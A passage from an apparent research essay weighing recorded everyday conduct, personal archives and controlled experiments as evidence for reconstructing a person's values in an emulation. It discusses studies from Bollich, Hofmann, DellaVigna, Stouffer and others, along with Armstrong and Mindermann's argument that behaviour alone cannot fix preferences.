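This is a high correlation between two acts on different days, and it shows that laboratory behavior can predict conduct. But by the last step the game was almost the same as the event it predicted. The improvement did not extend to a second measure, in which Wang and Navarro-Martinez tracked which links participants clicked in an email about volunteering. An examiner using this method would need a separate game for every kind of occasion that matters in a person's life.

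Economists hope the games will help explain much more than charity collections. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals. Of these, 34 named real settings that the games should help explain, and the largest group of settings was social and household interactions. The review describes the games' external validity as still largely unresolved.

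These experiments weaken the case for relying on games, but they do not show that records of a person's life are better. A stranger's request for a donation is also a single small event, and it involves nobody the person knows. The case for using everyday conduct requires evidence that ordinary days contain enough morally relevant behavior to record, and that this behavior is stable enough to describe a person.

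### What a year of sampled recording would hold

In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) collected evidence of everyday conduct with the Electronically Activated Recorder, a pocket device that automatically records sound at intervals, for less than a minute each time. They used recordings from 186 people in three groups: 11 women with rheumatoid arthritis, 73 healthy adults in a meditation trial, and 102 people who were in treatment for breast cancer or living with a partner who was. Participants knew researchers would code their daily behavior, but the researchers did not mention morality.

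Three coders listened independently to every clip in which the participant spoke and marked whether it contained any of 14 behaviors. Seven were positive (showing affection, thanking, praising, sympathizing, offering help or support, apologizing and expressing hope) and seven were negative (sarcasm, bragging, condescension, complaining, criticizing, blaming and pessimism). People differed a lot. On average they criticized someone in 4.6% of clips, but one woman did so in 22.2% and ten people in none.

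To find out whether such differences last, Bollich and colleagues compared two weekends for the participants who had worn the recorder twice. The average correlation between the weekends was 0.47 over four weeks in the arthritis group and 0.52 over ten weeks in the meditation group. The benchmark habits, which had no moral content, such as how often a person says "the" or uses a preposition, were no more stable, at 0.26 and 0.45. In the meditation group, which was larger, apologizing (0.84), offering help (0.83) and complaining (0.78) were very stable, while thanking (0.05) and bragging (0.01) were not stable at all.

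Longer recording would help with the less stable behaviors. If two single weekends correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k weekends should correlate at kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), according to a standard formula in psychological testing. For a behavior with r = 0.52, ten weekends raise the correlation to 0.92. For thanking, even 52 weekends raise it only to about 0.73. The formula assumes that the person does not change and that every weekend is an equally good sample. These calculations illustrate what advocates of conduct mean by repetition, since a single laboratory session is comparable to one weekend at best.

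The stability could also come from people's circumstances staying the same, which Bollich and colleagues say they cannot rule out. A man whose wife is seriously ill will sound sympathetic every weekend because his situation hasn't changed. An emulation of him might be in a very different situation and might not behave the same way.

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. They asked whether, in the past hour, each person had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. People reported such an act in 28.9% of the 13,240 replies. Half of these acts concerned care or harm, 12.8% honesty and 4.8% loyalty.

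The replies also showed that people who had benefited from a good deed were more likely than average to do one later the same day, while those who had done a good deed were more likely to do something they considered wrong. The result of a dictator game might therefore depend on what the player did earlier that day, which is one more reason to observe people repeatedly.

Prompts may inflate the count, because a person who is asked about morality five times a day will start looking for it. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) raise this concern in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. People in their research estimated that 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality. Coders found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 recorded snippets from 542 other people, and a separate analysis of Facebook posts gave 2.2%.

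These rates give a rough estimate of how much data each method would collect from one person in a year. Participants in the breast cancer group, whose devices recorded 50 seconds every nine minutes, averaged 78 clips with speech in a weekend. If a weekend counts as two days and weekdays are similar, that is about 14,200 clips a year. A participant using the phone method would receive 1,825 prompts a year and, at the median response rate of 80% in Hofmann and colleagues' study, would answer 1,460.

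| What is counted | Rate | Expected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help or support (Bollich and colleagues) | 20.6% of clips | 2,930 |
| Criticizing | 5.1% of clips | 730 |
| Thanking | 3.4% of clips | 480 |
| Apologizing | 1.1% of clips | 150 |
| Bragging | 0.13% of clips | 19 |
| All 14 behaviors together | 62 per 100 clips | 8,800 |
| Talk with moral content (Atari and colleagues) | 4.7% of clips | 670 |
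| Moral or immoral events reported by phone (Hofmann and colleagues) | 28.9% of replies | 420 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 20, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Bollich and colleagues count an offer to carry a bag as a moral behavior, but few people would report it as a moral event. Illness probably also raises the first total. At the arthritis patients' rates of about 32 behaviors per 100 clips, the first total would be roughly half as large.

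All three methods only sample the day. Recording fifty seconds in every nine minutes covers about 9% of the time, so continuous recording would gather about 11 times as much sound. Researchers deliberately keep the share low. *Conversational Time Travel*, another study with the same device, lists the small fraction of the day recorded (2.5% with 30-second clips) as its first privacy safeguard.

A year of recording would thus show very well how a person treats the people around them, but it would reveal much less about what they do when two values conflict. Of the 420 events reported by phone, about 54 would concern honesty and 20 loyalty, including acts the person only witnessed or heard about. None of the studies counted conflicts between honesty and loyalty.

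Sound recordings also have limits, as Bollich and colleagues point out. Sound does not reveal a person's motives or cheating, which is usually silent, and clips of under a minute give little context. Coders agreed almost perfectly on apologies but hardly at all on pessimism. In *Associations between psychometrically assessed life history strategy and daily behavior*, participants could listen to their clips in private and delete any before the researchers heard them. The deleted clips may well include some of their worst behavior.

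### Recording a whole life

Lifelogging is an attempt to record a person's life without sampling. Its best-known pioneer was Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, who began scanning his papers in the late 1990s. This grew into MyLifeBits, a project that stored his letters, photos, emails, phone calls and the web pages he visited in one searchable database. Bell also wore the SenseCam, a camera that hung from the neck and took pictures automatically when its sensors detected a change, such as a new room or a person coming near. He wanted an aid to memory, and for years the main difficulty was that no one had time to look through so much material.

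Recent wearable recorders, such as the Bee wristband and the Limitless pendant, use language models to turn a day's speech into transcripts and summaries that the wearer can search. For a value baseline, it would be wise to keep the original audio as well, because a transcript may not show whether "Nice job" was praise or contempt.

A more ambitious proposal is to train models on first-person video. A thousand volunteers would wear cameras for about 14 hours a day over five years, producing some 25 million hours of footage at an estimated cost of less than $2 million. A model would learn to predict what a person does next from everything their camera has recorded so far. The rationale is that text is so far removed from thought that many different minds could have written the same page, while continuous video of what someone saw and did is consistent with fewer minds. Video does not capture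 inner thoughts, a limitation noted in the proposal. The proposal includes cost estimates but no results, so it is unclear how much closer the extra footage would bring a model to a person's values.

Turchin considers most video useless for now because it contains so little information per hour that a written description could replace it. His doubt about microphones, that they miss past events, private matters and unspoken thoughts, also applies to cameras. A woman of 60 who buys a recorder today cannot record the night 30 years ago when she decided to leave her church, and even if she had worn one then, it might have recorded only that she lay awake.

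But a decision like hers has consequences, and many of these leave records. Her monthly donation to the church stops, she spends her Sunday mornings on something else, and her messages to her sister are shorter for a year. Most people's banks and phones have long kept such records automatically, so the records go back further than data from any device bought now.

In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* (2019), Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire used two million bank transactions from 2,193 account holders to train a program to predict the account holders' questionnaire scores. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.15 on average for the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, and at 0.33 for materialism, the importance a person attaches to owning things.

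Materialism is the closest of these to a value, and its correlation of 0.33 is clearly better than chance, but it is not much help in judging one individual. It accounts for about 11% of the differences between people, and it makes the typical error of a guess only about 6% smaller than assuming that everybody is average.

Someone who trusts conduct over test answers could object that the study treats the questionnaire as the truth. If a man calls himself unmaterialistic but buys a new watch every spring, the study will count the program as wrong for inferring from the watches that he is materialistic. The objection has some force, but the study cannot show whether his answer or the program's inference was wrong. An examiner can avoid the problem by comparing conduct directly instead of inferring a trait from spending. If a person gave away 8% of their income every year for 20 years, including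 the year they lost their job, the examiner could check whether an emulation's later conduct matches that record.

### What a complete recording would still miss

Even a recording of every waking hour from birth would leave out the choices a person never faced, such as whether to take a bribe that nobody offered. People arrange their lives to avoid some of these choices. Levitt and List mention passersby who cross the road so they don't have to refuse a beggar. A camera would show them crossing but not necessarily why, since people usually cross roads for other reasons.

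Footage would often leave out a person's reasons too, as a bank statement does. If a man visits his father every Sunday mainly because he hopes to inherit, an emulation of him that stood to inherit nothing might stop going, and an examiner who had only the footage could mistake this for a change in his values.

People remember some choices all their lives, such as whether to report a colleague's fraud or take in a relative's children. If such a choice comes up about once in ten years, a year of recording has roughly a 10% chance of including one, and five years have a 39% chance. Forty years would include about four, each involving different people and stakes. If a woman protected her brother in one of them and reported her employer in another, we could not tell from the recording whether she would have reported her brother.

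## The case that controlled tests must come first

A recording of the woman who protected her brother and reported her employer leaves several explanations open. She may put family before honesty, she may have disliked her employer, or she may have expected the fraud to come out anyway. People who would put controlled tests first doubt that more recording would show which explanation is right. If two explanations predict the same act in every situation she meets, a longer record will fit both, but an experimenter can set up a situation in which the two explanations predict different acts.

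Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (1992) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that methodologists distinguish it from the statistical problem of having too few observations. Manski (2026) adds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that identification problems persist however large the sample grows. Recording a man for ten weekends instead of one gives a more reliable estimate of how often he apologizes, but it may never show whether he apologizes from remorse or to avoid an argument.

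### Two people with the same archive

Let w be how much a person cares about the recipient of a gift, and s the pull of being watched, which is zero when nobody is watching. Suppose the person gives when

10w + s > 6

where 6 is the cost of giving. Anna and Ben have the values below, and everyone who ever asked them for something did so in public.

| | w | s when watched | Total in public | Total in private |
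|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7 | 0 | 7 (gives) | 7 (gives) |
| Ben | 0.1 | 6 | 7 (gives) | 1 (refuses) |

Anna's and Ben's archives could be identical even if each recorded ten thousand gifts. If the requests had varied in cost, an examiner could see that both people give when the cost is at most 7 and refuse when it is higher. This shows that concern and the pull of being watched add up to 7 for each person, but not how much each motive contributes. One anonymous game at a cost of 6 tells them apart, because Anna gives and Ben refuses. An experimenter could also vary the cost of anonymous requests to find 10w directly, then subtract it from the public total to get s.

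Manski recommends that researchers report every answer that fits the data and their credible assumptions. Here, if neither w nor s can be negative, the public archive shows only that w is between 0 and 0.7. A person would give in private at some values in that range and refuse at others.

The difference could matter a great deal for an emulation in new surroundings. A faithful emulation of Ben would stop giving if its operators let it donate without anyone knowing, and an examiner could misread this as a change in values, as with the man who visited his father in the hope of an inheritance. An examiner could also make the more serious mistake of accepting a faulty reconstruction of Anna that had ended up with Ben's values, because it would pass every check made while someone was watching.

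*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) uses a model and a field experiment to separate two motives for giving to door-to-door solicitors, the pleasure or satisfaction of giving and the discomfort of refusing in person. In 2008, solicitors approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, announcing the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box they could check to decline it. Given this notice, people who like giving should try to be at home, while people who give only because refusing is unpleasant should avoid the solicitor.

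Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box lowered it by 23%. The box also reduced the share of households that gave, by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. The decrease in giving came from gifts of $10 or less, and only one household gave by mail or online instead. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing the hospital's solicitor felt as bad as losing $3.75, and that half the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter.

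The experiment showed the mix of motives in the whole group, but not the motive of any one household, because each household received only one version of the visit. To learn one person's motives, an examiner would have to make similar requests of that person under both conditions.

### Why control matters more than realism

The door-to-door experiment achieved controlled variation outside a laboratory, but such variation is much easier to arrange inside one. Falk and Heckman (2009) show this with the example of wages and effort in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*.

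In a real firm, a well-paid employee may work hard out of gratitude, in the hope of promotion, or because the firm hires only hard workers. In a gift-exchange game, some players act as firms and offer wages, and others act as workers and choose how much effort to give. Effort costs the workers money, and nobody can enforce more than a minimum. The experimenter removes the prospect of promotion and the firm's choice of worker, and higher wages still bring more effort. Falk and Heckman also answer the complaint that laboratory stakes are trivial. In one version of the game, the payments equalled three months' income, and people still repaid generosity.

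Proponents of controlled tests accept that being watched can change behavior. They point out that an experimenter can measure the effect by filming the players, hiding them from one another, or also hiding their choices from the experimenter. A person's archive rarely contains the same request under all three conditions.

They also reply to the study of sports-card dealers, whose fairness seemed to depend largely on reputation. Students in a laboratory and dealers at a card show act under different conditions, and an emulation would live under a third set, perhaps with no rent to pay and with engineers logging what it does. Neither result is automatically the better guide to how the emulation would act. The weak link between games and conduct in the field is a good reason to doubt that an anonymous game measures the same w that governs a person's life, but conduct in one part of life may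 also be a poor guide to conduct in another.

### Why behavior alone does not fix preferences

Even a perfect experiment needs an assumption about how people decide. The example of Anna and Ben relies on the assumption that people add w and s and act on the total. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without some assumption about how a person turns preferences into acts, the person's behavior is consistent with any preferences.

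They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The reward function R gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The policy π lists what the person does in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into the policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if p(R) = π.

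The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So if a woman feeds the hungry every day, her behavior alone can't rule out that she wants them to starve and is very bad at making that happen.

It is tempting to dismiss such explanations and choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations come close to the shortest possible length:

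- The person values nothing and simply carries out the policy.
- The person values exactly what they do and chooses it perfectly.
- The person dislikes exactly what they do and always picks the worst option.

Reversing both the preferences and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation. Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

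This result also applies to the laboratory, because it assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including every possible experiment. To infer the person's values, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as a mistake. These cannot come from observation alone. People often agree in their judgments of one another because they share many of these assumptions.

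A common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and slip at random, less often when more is at stake. For Anna and Ben, a standard version gives:

chance of giving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6 − 10w − s))

Both then give 73% of the time in public. In private, Anna still gives 73% of the time, but Ben gives only 0.7% of the time. An anonymous gift is about 109 times as likely from Anna as from Ben. A refusal is only 3.7 times as likely from Ben as from Anna, because she also refuses 27% of the time. Three refusals in a row are about 50 times as likely from Ben, so an examiner who allows for slips should repeat the game.

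Noisy rationality works badly when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man buys lottery tickets every Friday and regrets it every Saturday. If his errors are random, so many purchases suggest that he wants the tickets, but if he gives too much weight to immediate pleasure, he may really prefer to save the money. The examiner could ask him, but would have to assume that his answer is reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

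Another complication is that people learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who tries to infer what someone wants while that person is still learning how to get it. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about the learner, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. A diary from someone's first years as a parent, for example, may contain many choices that reflect inexperience more than values.

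Once an examiner has settled on an assumption about errors, observing a person in varied circumstances becomes very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behavior, cites a 2022 proof that preferences inferred from behavior in several environments can carry over to a new one, even if the observer cannot determine them completely. The proof applies when actions have sufficiently different consequences in those environments.

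Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house that only four tens could beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think his confidence means he holds the tens. We could find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though we would still be relying on assumptions about how people behave.

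*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) applies a restricted version of this argument to personal archives. If two possible worlds would produce the same records, passively collecting more records cannot show which one is real. An intervention or a reliable statement from the person can distinguish them.

### How archives come to mislead

So far we have assumed that the archive is an accurate and complete record of Anna's and Ben's gifts, but real archives have errors and gaps. On September 3, 1860, in a field behind his house, Charles Dickens burned what he called the accumulated letters and papers of twenty years. Slater's *Dickens* (2021) explains that he was reacting to what he saw as the misuse of famous people's private letters after their deaths. According to the Charles Dickens Museum's *Interesting Dickens letters*, he burned most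 of the letters that other people had sent him, but many people kept the ones he wrote. Readers today may therefore have his reply to a request without the request, which makes it hard to judge whether a refusal was harsh. Deleting messages because of their content also biases the record. If someone deletes the messages from every quarrel, the remaining ones will make that person seem calmer than they were, no matter how large the archive is.

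People also write differently for different readers. Monica Jones, a university lecturer, was the poet Philip Larkin's companion for decades. Her biographer, John Sutherland, had known her in the 1960s and later read thousands of pages of her papers. The Canberra Times reports that he was shocked by the racism and nastiness she shared with Larkin, and that he could not decide which Monica was "more real". She may have hidden these attitudes from acquaintances, exaggerated them for Larkin, or both. A record of what she said to colleagues would support a very different baseline for her values than her letters to Larkin would.

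Even an honest and complete record can mislead, because people have unequal opportunities to act on their values. In *The Importance of Being Asked*, Varese and Yaish (2000) analyzed data on people who did and did not rescue Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. A direct request for help made a rescue much more likely, and few people who were asked refused. Some people who rescued no one may have had the same values as the rescuers but never been asked to help. In *Altruism*, a working paper on the same subject, Varese and Yaish conclude that people are capable of more altruism than their observed acts suggest.

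However, Jews tended to ask people they knew for help, or to go through people they trusted, and Varese and Yaish suggest that rescuers had first signaled that they were willing to help. The fact that someone was never asked is therefore weak evidence about their values, and an examiner would find it hard to judge how weak.

The meaning of a record can also change with the period and the platform. A $20 donation was a larger sacrifice in 1980 than it is now. Until June 12, 2024, anyone on X, formerly Twitter, could see who had liked a post. Since then, only the post's author and the person who liked it can. Likes from 2023 and 2025 may look identical in someone's archive, although the earlier one was a public endorsement and the later one was nearly private.

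Chatbots now write some of the text that people keep, which adds another difficulty. Alpay and Alpay describe the notes of a diarist who was considering joining the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. A missionary had asked about the rest of the diarist's Sunday, and a chatbot's commentary, saved with the notes, said the missionary was planning to constrain the diarist. Software that mixed the two sources could attribute the chatbot's suspicion to the diarist. Alpay and Alpay propose labeling each record by its source and tracking what it derives from, so that five summaries of one claim do not count as five pieces of evidence.

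Finally, an examiner cannot repeat the events of a person's life under standard conditions. Suppose a woman wrote a letter in 1994 forgiving her sister for selling their mother's house. The letter may be the best evidence anyone has of how she forgives. But an emulation of her that remembers the sale and the letter cannot face the same injury for the first time, and any new injury would differ in many ways at once. Falk and Heckman count easier replication among the main advantages of tight control.

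### What a long archive can offer in reply

Defenders of archives can answer that circumstances sometimes change without an experimenter. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one condition of a choice, and an observer compares what people did before and after. In *Anonymity in giving in a natural context*, Soetevent (2005) created something close to this in 30 Dutch churches. For 29 weeks, each collection used either closed bags or open baskets, chosen at random. The baskets let neighbors see what a person gave. With baskets, giving to causes outside the church rose by 10% at first, but the effect later faded.

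If one of the churchgoers had recorded her gifts every week, her notebook would contain the comparison that Anna's and Ben's archives lack. It could even be a better measure than a single game, because one session in the first weeks would have overstated the lasting effect of being seen.

X's decision to hide who liked a post was another such event. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, compared likes on posts by accounts that people might not want to endorse publicly, such as politicians and extremists, with likes on posts by less risky accounts, such as singers and gamers. Across 153,704 posts with 324 million likes, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it, they found no detectable rise in likes for the risky accounts. In a separate experiment with 203 users, some participants,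 particularly those with more education and income, reported being modestly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group averages barely differed. Being watched may have little effect here, or people may still have worried about the post's author, who could see their names.

An examiner could try the same comparison on one person. Suppose a woman liked ten gardening posts and two political posts each month before the change, and ten gardening posts and six political posts each month after it. The steady gardening figure suggests that she wasn't just spending more time on X. But the change came during an American election campaign, which could also explain the four extra likes. With only one person and one date, the examiner cannot look for such problems by comparing many accounts, as Chuai and colleagues could.

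Natural experiments can therefore help with the identification problem and with audience effects if little else changed at the same time. They also make some changes of platform usable as evidence. They cannot recover burned letters or show how a person would answer a request that nobody made.

Another reply is that a long archive shows a person in many roles, such as employee, parent, customer and stranger abroad. Under the simple rule in the example, one unwatched request at a cost of 6 would separate Anna from Ben. An online donation that no friend knew of would still appear on a bank statement. A rare request is also more likely to come up at least once across many contexts, which reduces the problem of unequal opportunity.

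But people partly choose their contexts. In the door-to-door experiment, 12% of the households that could check the opt-out box did so, and their records would contain no refusal because no solicitor reached them. Unwatched acts, especially refusals, are also less likely to leave a trace. Recording thousands more choices from the same few contexts would not solve either problem.

Defenders can also compare private and public records of the same event. If a manager praises a departing colleague in a speech and writes to her husband that evening that she is glad to see him go, the letter shows that the speech was at least partly for the audience. New private records can also change how readers see a person's whole life. The London Review of Books' *Philip Larkin* describes how his letters to Monica Jones, published in 2010, changed the earlier impression of his mind and personality. A review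 in The Independent found that the letters should weaken his reputation for misogyny, although they also contain glimpses of anti-Semitism and other prejudice.

Using private writing is the most direct way to avoid the influence of an audience, but a private letter also has a reader whom the writer may want to please. It does little about the problem that people choose which records to keep, since they have more reason to destroy what they wrote in private. The Independent reports that Larkin told Jones his diaries contained much more of the prejudice, and the diaries were destroyed soon after his death.

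None of these replies gives the examiner a choice to repeat with the emulation. The churchgoer's notebook might reveal a great deal about why she gave, but nobody could recreate her congregation, her income that year and the neighbor in the next seat. Falk and Heckman regard experiments, surveys and field data as complements, and the notebook would still help the examiner decide which motives to test. The examiner would also need answers she gave before the scan to requests simple enough to repeat under the same conditions.

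## Whether values read from a person's writing match test scores and conduct

An examiner who relies on letters or a diary assumes that a reader can tell from them what the writer valued. Sociologists in the 1920s made the same assumption. Ernst Krueger noted in *The Value of Life History Documents for Social Research* (1925) that they increasingly used such papers as data, but that nobody had seriously studied whether the papers were valid evidence. Samuel Stouffer's *An Experimental Comparison of Statistical and Case History Methods of Attitude Research* (1930) was an early attempt to test whether they were.

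### Four readers and an attitude test

Stouffer chose a controversial subject, the laws that then prohibited alcohol in the United States. In autumn 1929, 238 students at the University of Chicago took a test of their attitude to prohibition. Each also wrote about 1,000 words on their experiences with drinking and the liquor laws, and their feelings about them, from childhood on. They signed with random code numbers so that neither Stouffer nor their instructors would know who wrote what.

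The test was a list of 44 opinions, each with a fixed score. Stouffer explains that its designer, Hattie Smith, had 300 people sort 135 opinions into 11 piles, from most to least favorable to prohibition, and used their sorting to set the scores. She dropped opinions that people put in very different piles. A student's result was the average score of the opinions they agreed with.

Four graduate students then read all 238 life histories independently and marked on a line how favorable each writer was to the prohibition laws. The writers had summed up their own attitude in the last two paragraphs, so Stouffer told the judges to reach a tentative decision before reading that far. The judges' ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 on average, and the combined ratings of all four correlated with the test at 0.81.

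Random error in either measure lowers a correlation, and Stouffer corrected for this. He divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is how closely a measure agrees with a repetition of itself:

0.813 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 0.86

This figure is very high partly because of the subject. Many students were strongly for or against prohibition, and people are easier to rank when their views are far apart. Stouffer also worried that the four judges agreed because they had all trained in the same department. He therefore gave 99 of the papers, chosen to include fewer extreme cases, to the superintendent of the Illinois Anti-Saloon League and the secretary of an association that opposed prohibition. Although these two campaigners held opposite views on the law, their ratings correlated at 0.65 with each other and at a little over 0.7 with the graduate students'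 ratings.

In an earlier trial, twelve students wrote about liquor without a list of points to cover, and the rankings by different pairs of judges correlated at only 0.49. Stouffer blamed a lack of specific detail and the fact that most of the writers favored prohibition, which made them hard to rank. For the next trial he gave the writers a set of suggestions, and the agreement between two groups of judges rose to 0.96. That class had many extreme opinions, so the suggestions don't explain all of the improvement. The life histories in the main experiment were written on request about a single topic, so ordinary letters are probably harder to interpret.

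The judges also rated each writer's attitude to drinking itself. According to Stouffer, this rating correlated at −0.60 with their rating of the writer's attitude to the law, and at −0.58 with the test. Students who liked alcohol tended to oppose prohibition, but both methods found many exceptions, in about equal numbers. Asking only whether someone was "against alcohol" would therefore have confused two attitudes that the students distinguished.

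Stouffer acknowledged that the test and the life history both depend on what the student chose to report. He did not check whether students who wrote in favor of prohibition drank alcohol themselves, and he thought such a check would probably be impossible. The students would have had to give up their anonymity so that someone could question their acquaintances, and the interviews would have produced a large amount of unstructured data.

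### Judging character from a life story

An attitude toward one law is much narrower than a person's values. The psychologist Gordon Allport wanted to use personal papers to study whole personalities, and in 1942 he wrote a monograph for the Social Science Research Council, *The Use of Personal Documents in Psychological Science*. Narrative Psychology, an online guide to the field, describes him as a supporter of rigorous experiments who also argued for other methods. For many years, his personality seminar discussed 300 letters that one woman wrote between the ages of 58 and 70.

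Allport also took part in one of the few early checks on such material. *In Stories We Trust* (Howard, Maerlender and colleagues, 1992) describes how he, Bruner and Jandorf collected life histories from 90 people who had lived through Nazi rule in Germany. One of the three interviewed ten of these people. Independent judges compared summaries of the interviews with summaries of the written histories and found 95% agreement. This suggests that the histories were read accurately, but interviewees can repeat the same omissions and excuses that they wrote down. Predicting later events in a person's life is a harder check, and Howard and colleagues cite a 1971 book by Dailey in which judges who read fragments of a life story did this better than chance.

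Howard and colleagues used autobiographies, averaging 13 pages, that 22 psychology students had written for a class before they knew of any research. Three readers rated each writer's assertiveness, trustworthiness and writing ability. Each student also filled in questionnaires, and a friend, roommate or sibling filled in matching ones about the student. Other raters scored the students' written answers to imaginary situations. Howard and colleagues estimated each method's validity from its agreement with the others, and found that the autobiographies did as well as instruments designed for the purpose.

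With 22 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so validities that appear equal could in fact differ greatly. The measure of trustworthiness is also doubtful, because the students' questionnaire was a scale of interpersonal trust, which mainly measures how far someone expects other people to keep their word. A dishonest person could score high or low on it. If readers of a student's autobiography reached a different judgment from the student's score, they could easily be right.

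### Turning words into scores

Careful reading by several judges is slow. Stouffer's judges needed about three weeks for fewer than 240 short papers, so an archive of a million words needs software. In the oldest method, a researcher makes a list of words that indicate a value, such as "honest", "truth" and "lie" for honesty, and a program counts how often they occur. The program applies the same rule to every writer, and anyone can check the count. But it scores "I lied to her" and "I never lie" in the same way, and it misses any value that the researcher did not list.

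Another approach finds themes in the texts themselves. A program removes words such as "the" and "of", along with very rare ones, and looks for groups of words that tend to occur together in the same person's writing. If people who write "God" also tend to write "church" and "Bible", those words form a theme. A person's score for a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it. Researchers still have to choose how many themes to keep and what to name them.

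With enough data, a program can also learn which expressions correlate with a given test result. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues did this in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), using 700 million words, phrases and topics from the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had taken personality tests.

A language model can read a whole passage, so it can take account of who lied to whom and whether the writer was sorry. It also has expectations from its training text about what people are usually like, so it can produce a confident and plausible score even when the passage is uninformative.

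### What people write when asked about their values

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, compared people's open-ended written answers with their scores on the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire in which people rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives. The ratings give scores on ten broad values, including tradition, achievement, security and benevolence. The 767 participants, recruited online, wrote for at least six minutes about their most important values and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also completed the survey.

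The essays on values yielded 16 themes. Some matched the survey as one would expect. People who wrote about religion tended to score high on tradition and low on self-direction, and those who wrote about honesty scored slightly higher on benevolence. But most pairs of a theme and a survey value shared less than 1% of their variation. A few shared 4% (a correlation of 0.2) or more.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate the gap with one participant, Participant Z. In a short paragraph, Z wrote about treating everyone morally, earning money honestly, staying positive and looking forward. Z's survey scores, measured relative to Z's own average rating, were mostly close to zero. Boyd and colleagues conclude that the survey missed a coherent set of values that any casual reader can see.

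That seems to undervalue the survey a little. Z's score for power was −1.72, by far the most extreme of the ten, so Z considers wealth and authority over others much less important than everything else on the list. This fits the essay well, but nobody could have been sure of it from the essay alone, which does mention making money. People asked to name their values seldom list the things they don't care about, but on a questionnaire they have to rate those too. The rating for power matters because an emulation that had become hungry for power would be a serious failure.

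Boyd and colleagues also report that language predicted behavior better than the survey did. They measured behavior by what people wrote about their week, which software had sorted into 27 themes such as chores, family care, gaming, pets and yard work. Someone who writes mostly about God and church in the first essay may well mention church again in the second, partly because they went and partly because they like writing about it. This gives the first essay an advantage over the survey, which people answer with numbers. Few of the 27 themes concern moral conduct, and people with almost any values could spend a week doing laundry and watching television.

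A larger part of the project applied the themes to Facebook posts by 130,828 people. The values had sensible links to the activities people mentioned, but again both came from the same person's writing. Only 1,260 of these users had taken the survey.

### Rated goals and narrated goals

People may appear less selfish when they rate their goals than when they describe them freely. In *Moral Actor, Selfish Agent* (2014), Frimer, Schaefer and Oakes argue that rating goals on a list makes people see themselves as an audience would, while describing what it is like to pursue a goal returns them to their own point of view. According to their account of three studies, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, the goals in people's ratings were about equally concerned with helping themselves and helping others, but the goals in their narratives were mainly about helping themselves. The difference appeared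 in both individualist and collectivist cultures, though it was larger in individualist ones.

Frimer and colleagues then asked other people to play very generous or very selfish characters. The ordinary participants' rated goals resembled those of the generous characters, and their narrated goals resembled those of the selfish ones. In the last study, participants said the narrated motives were more realistic and the rated ones more idealistic. Their narratives became more moral when they were told to think idealistically, and their ratings became more selfish when they were told to be realistic.

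Narratives have their own slant, so they don't simply reveal the truth. A father describing his efforts to get promoted will write about deadlines and a difficult boss, and may not mention that he wants the money for his daughter's treatment, because to him it is obvious. Ratings are not merely a pose either, since people do sometimes live up to their ideals, at least when somebody reminds them. An examiner who has both narratives and ratings could check whether the emulation shows the same gap between them as the original did. If the emulation's stated ideals matched its everyday ambitions perfectly, it would be a different person from the original, though possibly a better one.

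### Language models as readers

Di Cursi and colleagues' results from Facebook posts give reasons for caution about using language models to infer personality, even though the models read much better than word counts do. Each of the 125 users had written at least 25 posts, and the median user had written 867 words in total. The researchers compared four models' personality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the users' own scores. They also had the models fill in the questionnaire without reading any posts.

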